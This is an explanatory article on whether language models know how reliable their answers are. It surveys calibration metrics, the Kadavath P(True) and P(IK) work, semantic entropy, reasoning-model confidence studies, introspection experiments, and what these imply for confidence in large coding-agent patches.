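# What language models know about their own reliability, and why overconfidence matters in large code edits

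## What it means for a model to know how reliable it is

A language model is a computer program that has learned statistical patterns from a very large body of text and uses them to write more text. Claude, GPT and Gemini are well-known families of such models. Software developers now use them widely to write and change code, but cannot tell from the code alone how likely each change is to be right. Research on whether the model itself can estimate this is often called research on self-knowledge. In this research, a model knows how reliable it is if some number that researchers can get from it rises and falls with its actual success, whether or not the model is aware of anything.

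### How a model writes code, and what counts as right

A model reads and writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, picks one (usually with some randomness), adds it to the text and starts again. Multiplying the probabilities of the chosen tokens gives the probability of the whole output:

$$P(\text{output}) = p_1 \times p_2 \times \cdots \times p_T$$

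Here $T$ is the number of tokens, and $p_t$ is the probability the model gave to token $t$, given the prompt and the tokens before it. The product shrinks quickly with length. If every token had a probability of 0.99, the product would be about 0.37 for 100 tokens and about 0.00004 for 1,000 tokens, which is perhaps a hundred lines of code. Researchers therefore often take the $T$-th root, which gives 0.99 in both cases.

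Developers train a model in two main stages, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). In pre-training, the model learns from an immense amount of text and becomes a base model, which is good at continuing text and not much else. In post-training, developers turn the base model into an assistant by showing it examples of good answers and rewarding outputs that people prefer or that pass an automatic check, as code can. According to *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026), post-training tends to make a model's probabilities a worse guide to correctness, even when its answers improve.

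An agent is a model that works in steps with tools, reading files, editing them, running programs and looking at the results. On a coding task, its final product is a patch, the set of changes it makes to the existing code. A test suite, which is a collection of short programs that run the code and compare its behavior with the intended behavior, then checks the patch. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes the usual arrangement. Some tests fail on the old code and should pass once the patch has fixed the problem. Others already pass and should still pass afterward, to check that the patch has broken nothing else. The agent sees neither group, and its patch succeeds only if both pass. So when a study of coding agents reports a rate of correct patches, "correct" nearly always means that the patches passed the tests.

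### Four ways to get a confidence

Token probabilities are the easiest measure of confidence to get, since the model computes them anyway. But *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* (2026) points out that training rewards a model for predicting the next token, not for estimating whether a finished response is correct. A low probability may only mean that there were several good ways to phrase the answer. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, a study from Anthropic (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022), gives the example of "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president", two correct answers that have to share the probability between them. The difficulty mostly goes away when the model only has to choose a lettered option, because a single token is then the whole answer. It remains for a patch, which has many tokens and can usually be written correctly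 in many ways.

One can also ask the model how confident it is. An answer such as "80%" or "fairly sure" is its stated confidence, which papers mostly call verbalised confidence. Asking works on almost any task, including with models whose internals the developer keeps private, and stated confidence is the only kind that ordinary users see. However, the number changes with the wording of the question. Kadavath and colleagues used a variant they call P(True). They show the model a proposed answer, ask whether it is true or false, and measure the probability of the token for "true". P(True) therefore counts as internal confidence, an estimate that comes from the model's probabilities or activations rather than from what it writes.

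Sampling estimates confidence indirectly, by asking the model the same question many times and counting how many answers agree. If sixteen out of twenty agree, the confidence is 80%. This requires generating twenty answers instead of one. The estimate can also be misleading, because a model may make the same mistake every time, and *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (2025) notes that agreement does not guarantee correctness. With free text, someone first has to decide which answers mean the same thing. This is awkward for code, since two patches can differ in every line and behave identically.

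The remaining method uses the model's activations, the long lists of numbers that each layer of its network produces as it processes text. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on those numbers to predict whether the model's answer is right. This requires access to the network and a set of questions with known outcomes. In *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (2026), the probe uses the activations at the last token of the question, before the model starts its answer. Similarly, Kadavath and colleagues added an extra output to the model and trained it to predict which questions the model would get right. They call this prediction P(IK), the probability that "I know". They cautioned that such an output may have learned how hard a question is for anyone, and little about this model in particular.

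Studies disagree about which source of confidence is best, and *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) sets some of them side by side. Tian and colleagues (2023) found stated confidence better calibrated than probabilities estimated by sampling, Ni and colleagues (2024) found token probabilities better on less common questions, and Xiong and colleagues (2024) preferred agreement among samples to stated confidence. The studies disagree partly because the best source can change with the method of measurement, even when the answers stay the same. A claim that "the model is overconfident" therefore means little unless we know where the confidence came from.

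### Before the attempt and after it

It also matters when the model makes the estimate. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) separates in-advance confidence, an estimate of success before attempting a task, from after-the-fact confidence, an estimate once the work is done. In-advance confidence helps somebody decide whether to give the task to a model at all, while after-the-fact confidence helps them decide whether to accept the result. In-advance confidence is hard to get from models that reason at length before they answer, because the model may solve a short task in its reasoning before it gives the estimate. Barkan and colleagues switched that reasoning off for their single-step tasks.

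*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) opens with a case that shows the difference. An engineer wants an agent to fix an error in a login service. Before any code exists, the model estimates a 72% chance of success. Partway through the work, a second run of the same model, watching the first, estimates 78%. A run that reviews the finished patch estimates 92%, and another, told to look for bugs, still estimates 85%, but the patch fails.

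One failure proves little. Out of a hundred well-calibrated forecasts of 92%, about eight should be wrong, and this might have been one of them. Judging a forecaster requires many forecasts and their outcomes.

### Measuring the match

For $N$ patches, let $\hat p_i$ be the model's confidence in patch $i$, and let $y_i$ be 1 if the patch passes and 0 if it fails.

A model is calibrated if its stated probabilities match how often it is right. For example, of the patches it gives an 80% chance of passing, about 80% pass. Discrimination is the ability to give right answers higher confidence than wrong ones, whatever the exact values. A model can have either without the other, and the common metrics differ mainly in which of the two they measure.

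Overconfidence is the simplest measure, average confidence minus average accuracy, when that difference is positive:

$$\text{overconfidence} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\hat p_i - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} y_i$$

This measure compares two averages, so errors in opposite directions cancel. A model can score zero even if it is highly overconfident on hard tasks and highly underconfident on easy ones.

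Expected calibration error (ECE) avoids this. It sorts the predictions into $M$ groups, or bins, of similar confidence, takes the gap between confidence and accuracy in each bin, drops the sign, and averages the gaps in proportion to the size of the bins:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m)-\text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

The result depends on the choice of bins. Kadavath and colleagues use ten bins with an equal number of predictions in each, and other choices give different values for the same data.

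The Brier score needs no bins. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, so lower is better:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(\hat p_i-y_i)^2$$

If the true chance of success is $q$ and the model assigns it probability $p$, the expected Brier score is $(p-q)^2+q(1-q)$. The first term is zero only when $p$ equals $q$, so a forecaster does best by giving the true probability. The second term remains even then and depends on how hard the tasks are. A forecaster who knows only the overall success rate and always states it scores 0.25 when half the patches pass but about 0.17 when 22% do. Brier scores from different sets of tasks are therefore hard to compare.

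AUROC (the name comes from radar engineering and is best ignored) measures discrimination alone. It is the chance that a randomly chosen success got higher confidence than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting as half:

$$\text{AUROC} = \Pr(\hat p_{\text{success}} > \hat p_{\text{failure}}) + \tfrac12\Pr(\hat p_{\text{success}} = \hat p_{\text{failure}})$$

Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Add five points to every confidence and the AUROC stays where it was.

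### Ten patches

An invented example shows how far these measures can disagree. Three models each write ten patches, and each model gets five right.

| | Confidence in the correct five | Confidence in the wrong five | Overconfidence | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90% | 90% | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.41 | 0.5 |
| Model B | 90% | 80% | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.325 | 1.0 |
| Model C | 50% | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 |

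Model A has a single bin, with a confidence of 0.9 and an accuracy of 0.5, so its ECE is 0.40. Its Brier score is the average of five penalties of 0.01 and five of 0.81. Model B has two bins. The patches in its 90% bin are all right, a gap of 0.1, and those in its 80% bin are all wrong, a gap of 0.8, so its ECE is the average, 0.45. A single bin from 80% to 100% would lower the ECE to 0.35 without any change in the model. Model C's confidence is 50% and it is right half the time, so it is perfectly calibrated.

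Suppose a human reviewer has time to check five of the ten patches. Models A and C give no help in choosing, so the reviewer picks at random and on average finds two or three of the five bad patches. With Model B, the reviewer checks the five patches with the lower number and catches every mistake, even though Model B has the worst ECE of the three. Good calibration is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for helping a reviewer choose which patches to check. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) likewise criticizes ECE for failing to distinguish an uninformative but well-calibrated forecast from one that separates right from wrong.

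Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense lean toward calibration instead, because they consider AUROC harder to interpret and less useful once a model is in service. Calibration is clearly more useful for some decisions. If a company merges every patch with a confidence above 75%, it will merge five broken patches from Model B and none from Model C. Someone deciding whether to use the model would also rather hear "half of these will fail" than "80 to 90% sure". But Model C's fault is more serious, because rescaling can't fix it. Rescaling uses past outcomes to map a model's scores to better-fitting probabilities. It could turn Model B's 90% and 80% into something near 100% and 0%, but it can't separate Model C's good patches from its broken ones, because all ten have the same score.

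### The coding tasks behind the measurements

Most of the evidence on code comes from three benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with tests attached.

BigCodeBench has 1,140 fairly short Python programming tasks, with an average of 5.6 tests each, according to *Artificial or Just Artful?* (2025). *When Models Edit Too Much* (2026) plants small bugs in 400 of the benchmark's reference solutions to measure over-editing, which means changing more code than the task requires.

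SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real problem reports from 12 open-source Python projects, each paired with the code as it was before the fix. Professional developers screened the reports to remove those with vague descriptions or unfair tests.

*SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025) is the benchmark closest to large edits. It contains 1,865 problems from 41 code repositories, including private ones belonging to start-ups, and excludes trivial fixes. The reference patches average 107 lines across four files.

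OpenAI no longer recommends either SWE-bench set. For OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), reviewers examined 138 Verified problems that one of the company's models often failed and found serious faults in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of them. The leading models that OpenAI examined could also reproduce some of the original fixes or problem texts, which suggests that these were in their training data. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, but withdrew that recommendation in July 2026 after its own audit. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, which reports the audit, estimates that about 30% of the Pro tasks are broken.

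These faults can make a model's confidence look better or worse calibrated than it is. If a test requires a function name that nobody mentioned, a correct patch fails, and a model that was rightly sure of it looks overconfident. If the tests check too little, an incomplete patch passes and the model looks better calibrated than it is. OpenAI found both kinds of fault in SWE-bench Pro.

Measured overconfidence also changes as models get better at the task. On the public part of SWE-bench Pro, the pass rate of leading models rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. A model with those pass rates that gave every patch a 75% chance of passing would have been overconfident by about 52 points at the start and slightly underconfident at the end. Its AUROC would have been 0.5 throughout, because giving every patch the same estimate does not distinguish those that pass from those that fail. A measurement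 of overconfidence therefore applies only to the model and tasks tested, and one from 2025 or early 2026 should not be used to describe today's models.

### Three views of what models know

Researchers interpret the evidence in three ways. One view, which goes back to Kadavath and colleagues, is that models largely know what they know, because their probabilities match how often they are right when questions are asked in the right format. A second view, supported by both Barkan and colleagues and Kaddour and colleagues, is that a model's stated confidence is a poor guide to correctness, since it is usually too high and often barely differs between successes and failures. The third view is that the knowledge exists inside the model but its stated confidence doesn't reflect it accurately. This fits measurements cited in *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), in which probes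 on a model's activations distinguished right answers from wrong ones on questions where its stated confidence did little better than chance.

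## The case that models largely know what they know

Kadavath and colleagues wanted to train honest AI systems, and a system can hardly be honest about its confidence unless it can distinguish what it knows from what it doesn't. They tested four Anthropic models for this ability, ranging from 800 million to 52 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). Nearly all their tests used base models. They started with multiple-choice questions and moved toward open-ended ones, where confidence is harder to measure.

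### From multiple choice to P(True)

The largest models were well calibrated on a wide range of exam and puzzle questions when the prompt listed lettered answer options. This held even on LogiQA, a set of logic questions that were difficult for the models, and on TruthfulQA, which is designed to elicit common misconceptions. Calibration improved with model size in almost every case, and adding a few solved examples to the prompt improved it further. Kadavath and colleagues saw no noticeable correlation between accuracy and calibration across the many tasks in the BIG Bench collection, so a model could be bad at a subject and still give its answers suitably low probabilities.

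A model can choose well among options just by comparing them, though, and the best of three options may still be false. Replacing the last option with "none of the above" tested whether the model could judge an answer on its own merits. Accuracy and calibration both fell sharply, because even the largest model chose the new option too rarely. A true/false format worked much better. Given a question and one proposed answer, the 52-billion-parameter model was well calibrated except near 0% and 100%, where it was overconfident.

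The true/false format works with any answer, and on open questions P(True) applies it to an answer the model has just written. Judging its own answers is harder for a model than judging other people's, because it only writes answers it already rates as plausible. Without examples in the prompt, P(True) was poorly calibrated and typically near 50%.

Putting up to twenty worked examples in the prompt, each with the correct verdict, helped. Listing several of the model's own attempts before asking it to judge one of them also helped. For instance, if the question was who the third president of the United States was, the model would see that its attempts included Thomas Jefferson twice, John Adams, George Washington and James Monroe, and then judge whether Monroe was correct.

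With these changes, the largest model's P(True) separated good answers from bad ones on trivia, missing words in stories, arithmetic, school math problems and short Python functions. Answers it rated above 50% were far more likely to be right than its answers overall, and this advantage grew with model size. Kadavath and colleagues inferred that models improve faster at checking answers than at producing them. The list of other attempts helped less on math and code, where the answers are long.

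The twenty examples with verdicts improved the model's calibration much more than its AUROC. The model could already rank its answers to some extent by how likely they were to be correct, and the examples mostly taught it what confidence number to attach to each.

### Training a model to predict its own success

Unlike P(True), which requires an answer to judge, P(IK) is estimated from the question alone, so it is a form of in-advance confidence. To train it, Kadavath and colleagues had the model answer each trivia question thirty times. If twenty answers were right, they added twenty copies of the question labeled "I know" and ten labeled "I don't know" to the training data.

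P(IK) was very well calibrated on new trivia questions. Generalizing to other kinds of task was a harder test. The table shows the AUROC of the largest model's P(IK) after training on trivia alone, and after training on trivia, arithmetic, story completion and Python functions. Neither version was trained on the math word problems.

| Test questions | Trained on trivia only | Trained on four tasks |
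|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.864 | 0.873 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 |
| Story completion | 0.606 | 0.853 |
| Python functions | 0.687 | 0.881 |
| Math word problems | 0.624 | 0.752 |

The ranking carried over in part, and better in larger models, but the confidence scores themselves did not transfer well. On story completion, the trivia-trained model gave uniformly low scores, and its Brier score of 0.431 was much worse than the 0.25 it would have got by always answering 50%. On arithmetic, it ranked questions almost perfectly but was still badly calibrated. Most of these errors were toward underconfidence, which is unusual in this literature.

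P(IK) did change sensibly with new information, although its training had included only questions without supporting text. It was 18% for the question "What state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013?" and rose to 78% when the researchers put a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame before the question.

To test whether P(IK) measured only general difficulty, they trained two 12-billion-parameter models on different text and compared the models' P(IK) on trivia questions that only one of them got right. Model A's P(IK) averaged 46% on the questions that only A could answer and 41% on those that only B could answer. Model B's averaged 48% on its own questions and 41% on A's. Each model's estimate therefore reflected something specific to that model, but the difference was only about six points on average, and most of what P(IK) measures may well be general difficulty.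 P(IK) is still useful for deciding whether to accept an answer, but it is weak evidence of self-knowledge in a strict sense.

### Counting meanings instead of sentences

P(IK) needs training data with known answers, and P(True) works best with solved examples, but semantic entropy needs neither. *Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) proposed it because a model can phrase one answer in many ways. Entropy measures how spread out a set of probabilities is. It is zero when one outcome is certain and largest when all outcomes are equally likely. A model that might say either "Paris" or "It's Paris" has high entropy over sentences even though it knows the capital of France.

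The method first samples several answers to the same question, with some randomness. It then groups the answers by meaning. Two answers go into the same group if each implies the other in the context of the question, and a second language model makes that judgment. Finally, it computes the entropy over the groups. In the simplest version, which Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, call discrete, the probability of a meaning is just its share of the samples:

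$$SE = -\sum_{c}\frac{n_c}{M}\ln\frac{n_c}{M}$$

Here $M$ is the number of samples and $n_c$ is the number of samples in group $c$.

Suppose we ask a model ten times for the capital of Australia and get ten differently worded sentences. Seven of them name Canberra, two name Sydney and one names Melbourne. If we treated each sentence as a separate answer, the entropy would be $\ln 10 \approx 2.30$, the maximum for ten samples. Grouping by meaning gives

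$$SE = -(0.7\ln 0.7 + 0.2\ln 0.2 + 0.1\ln 0.1) \approx 0.25 + 0.32 + 0.23 = 0.80$$

If the groups had four, three, two and one members, the result would be 1.28, a sign that the model is close to guessing. If all ten sentences named the same city, the result would be zero, whether that city was Canberra or Sydney.

Kuhn and colleagues tested the method on OPT, a base model with 30 billion parameters. They sampled ten answers to each trivia question, and these had 1.9 distinct meanings on average when the model got the question right and 3.9 when it got it wrong. Farquhar and colleagues later tried the method on six assistant models from 2023, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, and five sets of questions. Averaged over the thirty combinations, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.790, against 0.691 for ordinary entropy and 0.698 for P(True). A probe scored 0.687, and did worse when it was trained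 on questions from a different dataset than the one it was tested on. Semantic entropy doesn't have this weakness because it isn't trained on particular questions.

The comparison counts slightly against Kadavath's method but supports the general view, because it suggests that models keep a usable signal of uncertainty after post-training as assistants. Farquhar and colleagues concluded that models are even better at knowing what they don't know than the earlier work had claimed; in their words, "they just don't know they know what they don't know." An outside program does the sampling, grouping and arithmetic, so whether this counts as the model's own knowledge depends partly on the definition, but it does count under the broad definition used here.

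An entropy of 0.80 can be used to rank questions, but it isn't a probability, so its calibration can't be measured. Group sizes do give a confidence whose calibration can be measured, since Canberra's seven samples out of ten amount to 70%. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) reports that base models are remarkably well calibrated in this sense on four sets of open questions, which is surprising because they are trained only to predict the next token.

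The proposed explanation relies on a mathematical link between calibration and the loss, the quantity that training minimizes. If a model were systematically too sure of its answers, a simple adjustment to its probabilities would lower the loss, and training that has gone well should leave few such easy improvements. This gives a reason to expect calibration, which had previously only been observed. But the reasoning covers only training to predict text. Training that rewards a model for pleasing people or passing tests minimizes a different quantity, so the theory allows the model to be miscalibrated.

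### Stated confidence after long reasoning

The evidence so far concerns internal confidence or sampling. The view would be more useful to ordinary users if it also held for the confidence that a model writes down. The best evidence for that comes from reasoning models, which write out a long chain of working before they answer. *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared six reasoning models with ordinary assistants built on the same four base models, each with about 32 billion parameters. It used six sets of 1,000 questions, two of them trivia-like and four from hard multiple-choice exams. Each model worked through the problem, assessed its confidence and picked one of ten categories, from "almost no chance" (0–10%) to "almost certain" (90–100%).

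In 33 of the 36 comparisons, the reasoning model did better on every measure of confidence. On the trivia set, ECE was 0.129 for Qwen2.5 and 0.042 for R1-Distill-Qwen, a reasoning model made from it. Qwen2.5 put more than 80% of its answers in the top two confidence categories. AUROC rose only from 0.769 to 0.782 for this pair, but from 0.675 to 0.777 for the GLM-4 pair. Greater accuracy doesn't explain the improvement, because on the other trivia-like set the GLM reasoning model was seven points less accurate than its ordinary counterpart and still had the better ECE and AUROC.

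(The paper's main results give two of the reasoning models, QwQ and Qwen3 in its thinking mode, identical scores to three decimals on every dataset. This is probably a copying error, so the count of 33 may be slightly off. A separate test, which used verbal categories without percentages, also favored Qwen3's thinking mode, with an ECE of 0.079 on trivia against 0.169 without thinking.)

Yoon and colleagues argue that the improvement comes from "slow thinking", such as trying alternatives and backtracking. When they stopped the reasoning at various points and asked for a confidence, calibration improved steadily as the reasoning went on, but only in the reasoning models. Ordinary models also improved when shown three examples of slow thinking. GLM-4's ECE on trivia, for example, fell from 0.150 to 0.029.

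Their most direct test used another model, GPT-4.1, to edit R1-Distill-Qwen's reasoning. They then gave the edited reasoning back to R1-Distill-Qwen and asked again for an answer and a confidence. On trivia the results were:

| Reasoning given to the model | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 72.7% | 0.042 | 0.782 |
| Without the part about its own confidence | 72.2% | 0.063 | 0.763 |
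| Without phrases such as "I think" and "maybe" | 72.6% | 0.109 | 0.837 |
| Without alternatives and backtracking | 73.1% | 0.161 | 0.734 |
| No reasoning | 69.7% | 0.150 | 0.689 |

Removing the alternatives and backtracking left accuracy unchanged but eliminated the gain in calibration. Removing the part where the model explicitly considered its confidence made little difference. Models therefore seem to benefit much more from reasoning about the question than about their own confidence. But making them continue by adding "Wait" to the end of their reasoning did not reliably improve calibration further.

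I expect most readers of the edited text would also become more confident, because the editing kept only the material that supported the final answer. So the experiment shows that the content of the reasoning drives the model's confidence, but not that the model uses any internal sense of certainty. It could be judging the written argument much as an outsider would.

The size of the gain also depends on how the model is asked for its confidence. When Yoon and colleagues asked for a bare probability instead of a category, R1-Distill-Qwen's ECE on trivia was 0.184, hardly better than the ordinary model's 0.195, and on the other trivia-like set it was slightly worse than the ordinary model's. Its AUROC remained clearly higher on both. The better discrimination is therefore the more robust finding, since the better calibration depends a good deal on the ten categories. Even with the categories,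 R1-Distill-Qwen rarely chose a confidence below 55%.

Newer models provide similar evidence. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) covers four reasoning models, including Gemini Flash 3 and Kimi K2 Think. In four of seven comparisons, their stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones better than a measure based on token probabilities did. In ordinary models, the token-based measure always did better. However, stated confidence followed the model's commitment to its answer more closely than the answer's correctness.

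### Reports about internal states

A model can learn something about its reliability by reading its own working and finding it shaky, but anyone else reading that working could learn the same thing. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) tests for self-knowledge that an outside reader couldn't get this way. Its definition of introspective awareness requires a model's description of an internal state to be accurate, to depend causally on that state, and not to rely on reading the model's earlier output. The model must also represent being in the state before reporting it, a condition that the experiments support only indirectly.

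Such a test is difficult because the experimenter has to know what the model's internal state really is. Lindsey, who works at Anthropic, solved this by inserting a known state. To get a pattern for the word "dust", for instance, Lindsey recorded the model's activations when someone asked it to talk about dust, and subtracted the average for other words. Lindsey then told the model that somebody might inject a thought, asked whether it noticed one, and added the pattern to its activations during that conversation. To succeed, the model had to say yes and identify the concept. It also had to report the injection before mentioning the word, because otherwise it could have inferred the injection from its own text.

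Claude Opus 4.1, released in 2025, succeeded in about 20% of trials with the best choice of layer and strength. In 100 trials without an injection, it never claimed to notice one. The injections didn't make it more likely to say yes to unrelated questions, which rules out a general bias toward agreement. Base models often reported injections that hadn't happened, so they showed no net ability. Macar, Yang and colleagues, in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, also found moderate detection rates with no false positives, and concluded that the ability comes largely from post-training. Calibration, by contrast, tends to be best in base models.

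How the question is asked also affects whether models report an injection. When Lindsey asked Opus 4.1 only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, without mentioning injections, just 2 of 50 trials suggested any awareness. *Latent Introspection* describes a model whose written answers denied the injection while its inner layers carried a clear sign of it. Giving that model accurate information about how AI introspection works raised detection from 0.3% to 39.9%, while false positives rose by only 0.6 percentage points. Supporters of the view can fairly argue that when a model fails to report something, the question is often at fault.

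None of this directly measures whether a model knows that its answer is right. To know this by introspection, a model would need an internal state that goes along with being right and the ability to report that state. P(IK) and the probes are evidence for such a state. Lindsey's injections are evidence that models can report some states, but those states were concepts such as dust and poetry, and these experiments don't show that a sense of uncertainty is as easy to report. Even a model that reported its internal state perfectly could be wrong, for example if it firmly represented Sydney as the capital of Australia.

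In another experiment, more relevant to reliability, Lindsey inserted an out-of-place word, "bread", as though it were the model's own answer, and then asked the model about it. The model normally called the word an accident. But if Lindsey also injected the pattern for bread into the activations before that answer, the model accepted the word as intended. It was apparently checking the written answer against what it had been about to write. This adds to the case because Kadavath and colleagues had assumed that models typically have no explicit way to tell their own words from somebody else's. For a coding agent, such a check might catch accidental departures from its plan, but it would not catch a bad plan.

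### What the view concedes

Kadavath and colleagues, who hold this view, acknowledge its limits. They looked only briefly at how post-training harms calibration. Flattening an assistant's probabilities by a fixed amount largely restored its calibration on three sets of questions, but they warned that heavier post-training might do harm that such a simple correction couldn't undo. They also noted that a base model learns to imitate people, so their tests can't show whether it has a sense of what is true or only of what people would say.

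Semantic entropy, like other sampling methods, misses mistakes that a model makes consistently. In an announcement from the University of Oxford (2024), Farquhar said that the most dangerous failures come when a system does something bad but is "confident and systematic".

The largest weakness of this evidence is that nearly all of it comes from short questions with answers that a researcher can check against a key. Kadavath and colleagues did include code, but only single Python functions. To apply semantic entropy to longer text, Farquhar and colleagues had to break GPT-4's short biographies of 21 people into 150 claims, write questions for each claim and sample new answers to them. This worked because whether a biography gets someone's birthplace right doesn't affect whether it gets their profession right. Code is much harder to split up this way, because whether one line of a patch is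 right usually depends on the others.

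## The case that stated confidence is a poor guide to correctness

Ordinary users can only ask a model how sure it is. Researchers who have asked many models this question mostly find that the stated confidence is too high and falls too little as questions get harder.

### Too sure on hard questions, too unsure on easy ones

In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) gave six sets of questions to eleven models from 2024 and 2025. Five were reasoning models, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, and the rest were ordinary chat models such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.1. The researchers preregistered the study, committing to certain analyses in advance, which left them less room to pick out striking results afterward.

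On average, the models gave their favored answer an 88% chance of being right, and 79% of those answers were right. This nine-point overconfidence came from the harder tests. The models tended to be overconfident on logic puzzles from the LSAT, the American law school entrance exam, where their accuracy was 58.6%. They were also overconfident when judging ready-made answers, about half of which were deliberately false. On science questions and reading passages, where they did very well, every model except the smallest was underconfident. Psychologists described the same pattern in people in the 1970s and call it the hard-easy effect.

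Logic puzzles differ from science questions in many ways besides difficulty, so Michael and colleagues also wrote LifeEval, a test in which little besides difficulty changes. Each question gives a person's sex and current age. The model guesses the age at which the person will die and estimates the chance that the guess is correct to within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. US government life tables give the true chance for any guess. When the guess had to be within one year, the models' average confidence was 34.2% and the true chance was 9.6%. When it had to be within 20 years, their average confidence was 80.5% and the true chance was 92.0%.

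This pattern appears whenever confidence changes less than difficulty does. Here the true chance rose by 82 points between the hardest and the easiest questions, but confidence rose by only 46. A straight line through the two results, in percentages, is

$$\text{confidence} \approx 29 + 0.56 \times \text{true chance}$$

The line meets perfect calibration at about 66%. The models are overconfident where the true chance is lower than that and underconfident where it is higher. A forecaster who only partly notices how hard each question is would show the same pattern without any general tendency toward optimism, because their estimates would be too close to the average, which makes them too high for hard questions and too low for easy ones.

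The average overconfidence in a study therefore depends heavily on the questions, and Michael and colleagues acknowledge that the nine points of overconfidence they found partly reflect how hard their questions were. A better measure of self-knowledge is how closely confidence follows difficulty. On LifeEval, they calculated how fast overconfidence grew as the questions got harder. A value near 0 means confidence falls in step with rising difficulty, and a value near 1 means it hardly changes. Claude Haiku 3, a small model from 2024, scored 0.996, with an average confidence of 80% and a success rate of 53%. The chat models averaged 0.73 and the reasoning models 0.17. As a group, the reasoning models weren't overconfident on this test, with an average confidence of 53.5% and a success rate of 54.2%.

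So the study's strongest evidence against stated confidence comes from ordinary chat models, while its results for reasoning models agree with those of Yoon and colleagues. But the difficulty of a LifeEval question is unusually easy to judge, because the question states how much leeway the guess has, whereas it is seldom clear from a bug report how hard the bug will be to fix. Confidence can also stay almost flat on more conventional problems. *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* (2025) used 10,000 reasoning problems and found that five models mostly reported more than 90% confidence, although their accuracy varied widely.

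### Reasoning models seldom say "I don't know"

A model can also express doubt by declining to answer, and reasoning seems to make some models worse at this. *Thinking Out Loud* (Zeng, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) compared models that share a base model but differ in post-training. Among the 32-billion-parameter models, Qwen2.5 is an ordinary assistant, and R1-Distill-Qwen learned to reason from a stronger model's worked solutions. Skywork is R1-Distill-Qwen trained further with reinforcement learning, which rewards good outcomes.

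The table shows how reliable the models' stated confidence was on competition math and on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The last column gives the number of questions each model declined to answer on SimpleQA and a second factual test, FreshQA.

| Model | Math ECE | Math AUROC | SimpleQA ECE | SimpleQA AUROC | Questions declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 0.752 | 0.695 | 0.623 | 0.615 | 2,492 |
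| R1-Distill-Qwen | 0.240 | 0.813 | 0.702 | 0.611 | 76 |
| Skywork | 0.183 | 0.928 | 0.624 | 0.615 | 63 |

On math, each stage of reasoning training improved both calibration and discrimination. On SimpleQA, discrimination didn't change, and the models almost stopped declining to answer. Accuracy was 5.3% for Qwen2.5, 7.3% for R1-Distill-Qwen and 6.8% for Skywork, so the models hadn't learned many new facts, and most of the additional answers must have been wrong.

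Yoon and colleagues, by contrast, found R1-Distill-Qwen better calibrated than Qwen2.5 on trivia. The two studies are compatible because their questions differed in difficulty. R1-Distill-Qwen got over 70% of Yoon's trivia questions right, against 7% on SimpleQA. Reasoning can help a model find a mistake in a calculation, but not recall a date it never learned. Confidence that suits ordinary trivia is also far too high for SimpleQA, which is consistent with the hard-easy effect.

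The ECE comparison on SimpleQA is also a little unfair to the reasoning models. Zeng and colleagues calculated ECE only on the questions each model attempted, and the reasoning models attempted many that Qwen2.5 declined, which were probably harder.

The results are better among much larger models. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, declined only 81 questions, against 480 for the ordinary DeepSeek-V3, but it was more accurate on SimpleQA (29.7% against 21.4%) and better calibrated (an ECE of 0.324 against 0.515). Zeng and colleagues therefore apply their warning about a weaker grasp of the model's own limits mainly to small models. The loss of refusals still matters, because few users ask for a confidence percentage, and for the rest "I don't know" is the clearest warning a model can give.

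### Confidence as readiness to commit

Stated confidence may track a model's readiness to stand by its answer more closely than it tracks correctness. Dharshan Kumaran of Google DeepMind tested this in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*. In the first stage, a model answered a question and rated its confidence, with no hint that a second stage would follow. In the second stage, the model saw its answer again and either released it to a fictitious user or replied "I don't know". Kumaran could then use the first-stage confidence to predict both whether the answer was right and whether the model would release it.

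Stated confidence predicted the decision to release an answer better than it predicted whether the answer was correct. Across the experiment's eight models and 46 combinations of model, question set, prompt wording and rating scale, AUROC was on average 0.16 higher for release than for correctness. The difference was about as large in reasoning models as in ordinary ones. For token probabilities in the ordinary models, the difference was only 0.015.

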